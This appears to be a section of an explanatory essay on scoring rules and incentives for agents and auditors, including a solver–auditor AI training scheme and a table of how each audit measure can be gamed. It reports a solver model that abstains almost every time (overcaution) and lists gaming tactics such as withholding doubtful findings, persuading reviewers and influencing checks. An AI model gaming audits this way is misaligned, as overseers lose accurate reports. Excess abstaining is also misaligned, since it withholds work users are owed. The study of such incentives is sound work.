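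A principal rarely knows how cautious an agent is. Liu and Saona show that a payment rule that is proper for every $\theta$ can reveal only which outcome the agent thinks more likely, apart from some freedom when a report claims certainty. The older solution, which they credit to Lambert (2011), is to pay in lottery tickets, so that a score of 0.8 gives the agent an 80 per cent chance of a fixed prize. An agent that judges the lottery by its overall chance of winning then wants the highest expected score, however much it dislikes risk, as in the prize lotteries for forecasting contests.

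Tickets also remove the problem that random audits create for cautious agents. The principal can give a checked report a chance of winning equal to its score and an unchecked report a fixed chance of one half. The principal doesn't multiply the score to make up for rare checks, because a chance can't exceed 1, so rare checks weaken the incentive without distorting it.

### Paying the reviewer too

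Reviewers also need a reason to look. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, train two models together: a solver that answers or abstains, and an auditor that may flag the answer as wrong. In their basic model, the solver gains an extra reward $t$ from a persuasive wrong answer and loses $g$ if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns $k$ for a catch, pays $m$ for each inspection and loses a further $f$ for a false alarm. Neither gains by changing its behaviour when

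$$\text{share of good answers}=\frac{k-m}{k+f},\qquad \text{share of answers inspected}=\frac{t}{g}.$$

Doubling the solver's penalty $g$ halves the inspections but leaves the share of good answers unchanged, because if the solver gave more good answers, the auditor would catch too few bad ones to justify inspecting. With $m=0.2$ and $f=0.5$, raising the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer from 1 to 3 raises the share of good answers from 53 to 80 per cent.

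Training doesn't reliably settle at this balance, so a third program adjusts the rewards by trial and error to suit the principal's values. In the simplest version, the principal values a correct answer left alone at 1, a caught error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1. Agarwal and colleagues intend the ranking of these values to matter more than their sizes, but the sizes do affect behaviour. If the auditor catches more than about 73 per cent of errors and raises no false alarms, even a guess that is certain to be wrong is worth more to this principal than an abstention.

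On programming problems, the method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hallucinations by 52 per cent compared with the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, it reduced them by 32 per cent compared with a fixed right-or-wrong reward. When only the solver was trained, it abstained almost every time. The method needs someone to establish which answers were right, which is much easier for code than for most auditing.

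### Credit after several reviews

Sometimes a report passes through several reviewers before the principal sees a result. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, asks how to reward the effort behind the first report. Let $A$ be the chance that the final report is correct if the first one is, and $R$ the chance that the reviewers correct a mistaken first report. If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by $\Delta$, it raises the chance of a correct final report by $\Delta(A-R)$ and the chance that the first and final reports agree by $\Delta(A+R-1)$. If both effects are positive and $R$ is above one half, agreement is a better basis for a bonus than the correctness of the final report.

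Suppose effort raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, $A$ is 0.95 and $R$ is 0.7. Effort then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a correct result and 13 to the chance of agreement. If the effort costs the analyst 1 unit, a bonus for a correct result has to be 20 units to cover it, but a bonus for agreement only 7.7. If the reviewers copy the first report, agreement is certain whatever the analyst does, and only a bonus for a correct result can reward effort.

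In Ye's model, the analyst can't choose what to report after investigating. A real analyst could earn the agreement bonus by guessing what the reviewers will say, as the workers in Prendergast's model do. A principal that keeps the first report and later learns the truth should score the report directly against the truth.

### Findings written in prose

Auditors often write "the seal looks worn" instead of giving a probability. Asking a language model to grade the text directly can reward invention: Wu and Hartline found in 2024 that made-up comments could raise the expected grade of a review. Their alternative, ElicitationGPT, turns text into something a proper score can handle. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, describe the steps for students who review each other's homework:

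1. A language model summarises the instructor's reviews of an assignment as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
2. For each point, it decides whether the instructor's review of a given submission agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it.
3. It does the same for the student's review.
4. A proper score compares the two. Silence counts as a report of the base rate for that point.

A poor summary in the first step may mean students are scored on unimportant points, but it doesn't give them a reason to lie. Mistakes in reading the reviews can give them one, because such mistakes act like a reviewer's errors. Lu and colleagues also choose, from the proper scores that treat each point separately, the one that best matches the instructor's grades. This score matched the grades better than ElicitationGPT's original scores did.

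The method treats every statement as certain, which suited the student reviews but discards an auditor's uncertainty. With a baseline of 0.1, asserting a fault that the auditor believes exists with probability $p$ has an expected score of $(p-0.1)^2-(1-p)^2$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.55. The auditor would therefore assert its first three faults and leave out the fourth and fifth. Asking for a probability beside each written finding avoids this. The list of points also comes from the instructor, so students get no credit for noticing something that no instructor's review mentions. In an audit, where unexpected faults may matter most, the principal would have to add the agent's own findings to the list and check a sample of them.

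### Four measures on the same six findings

The table compares reporting only the first fault with honestly reporting all six. The approval rates assume the reviewer with error rates of 30 and 5 per cent. The last row uses random checks at a rate of 20 per cent, with each score divided by 0.2.

| Measure | First fault only | All six | What it rewards | How an agent can still game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
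| Precision | 0.95 | 0.575 | Near-certain findings | Withhold doubtful findings, add trivial ones |
| Approval rate | 0.67 | 0.42 | Findings the reviewer will accept | Study her opinions, write persuasively, withhold what she doubts |
| Average Brier score | −0.05 | −0.15 | Honest numbers on easy cases | Choose only cases that are nearly certain |
| Audited baseline-relative sum | 0.72 | 1.92 | Every finding that improves on the baseline | Send many weak findings if reports are free, exploit a wrong baseline, influence the checks |
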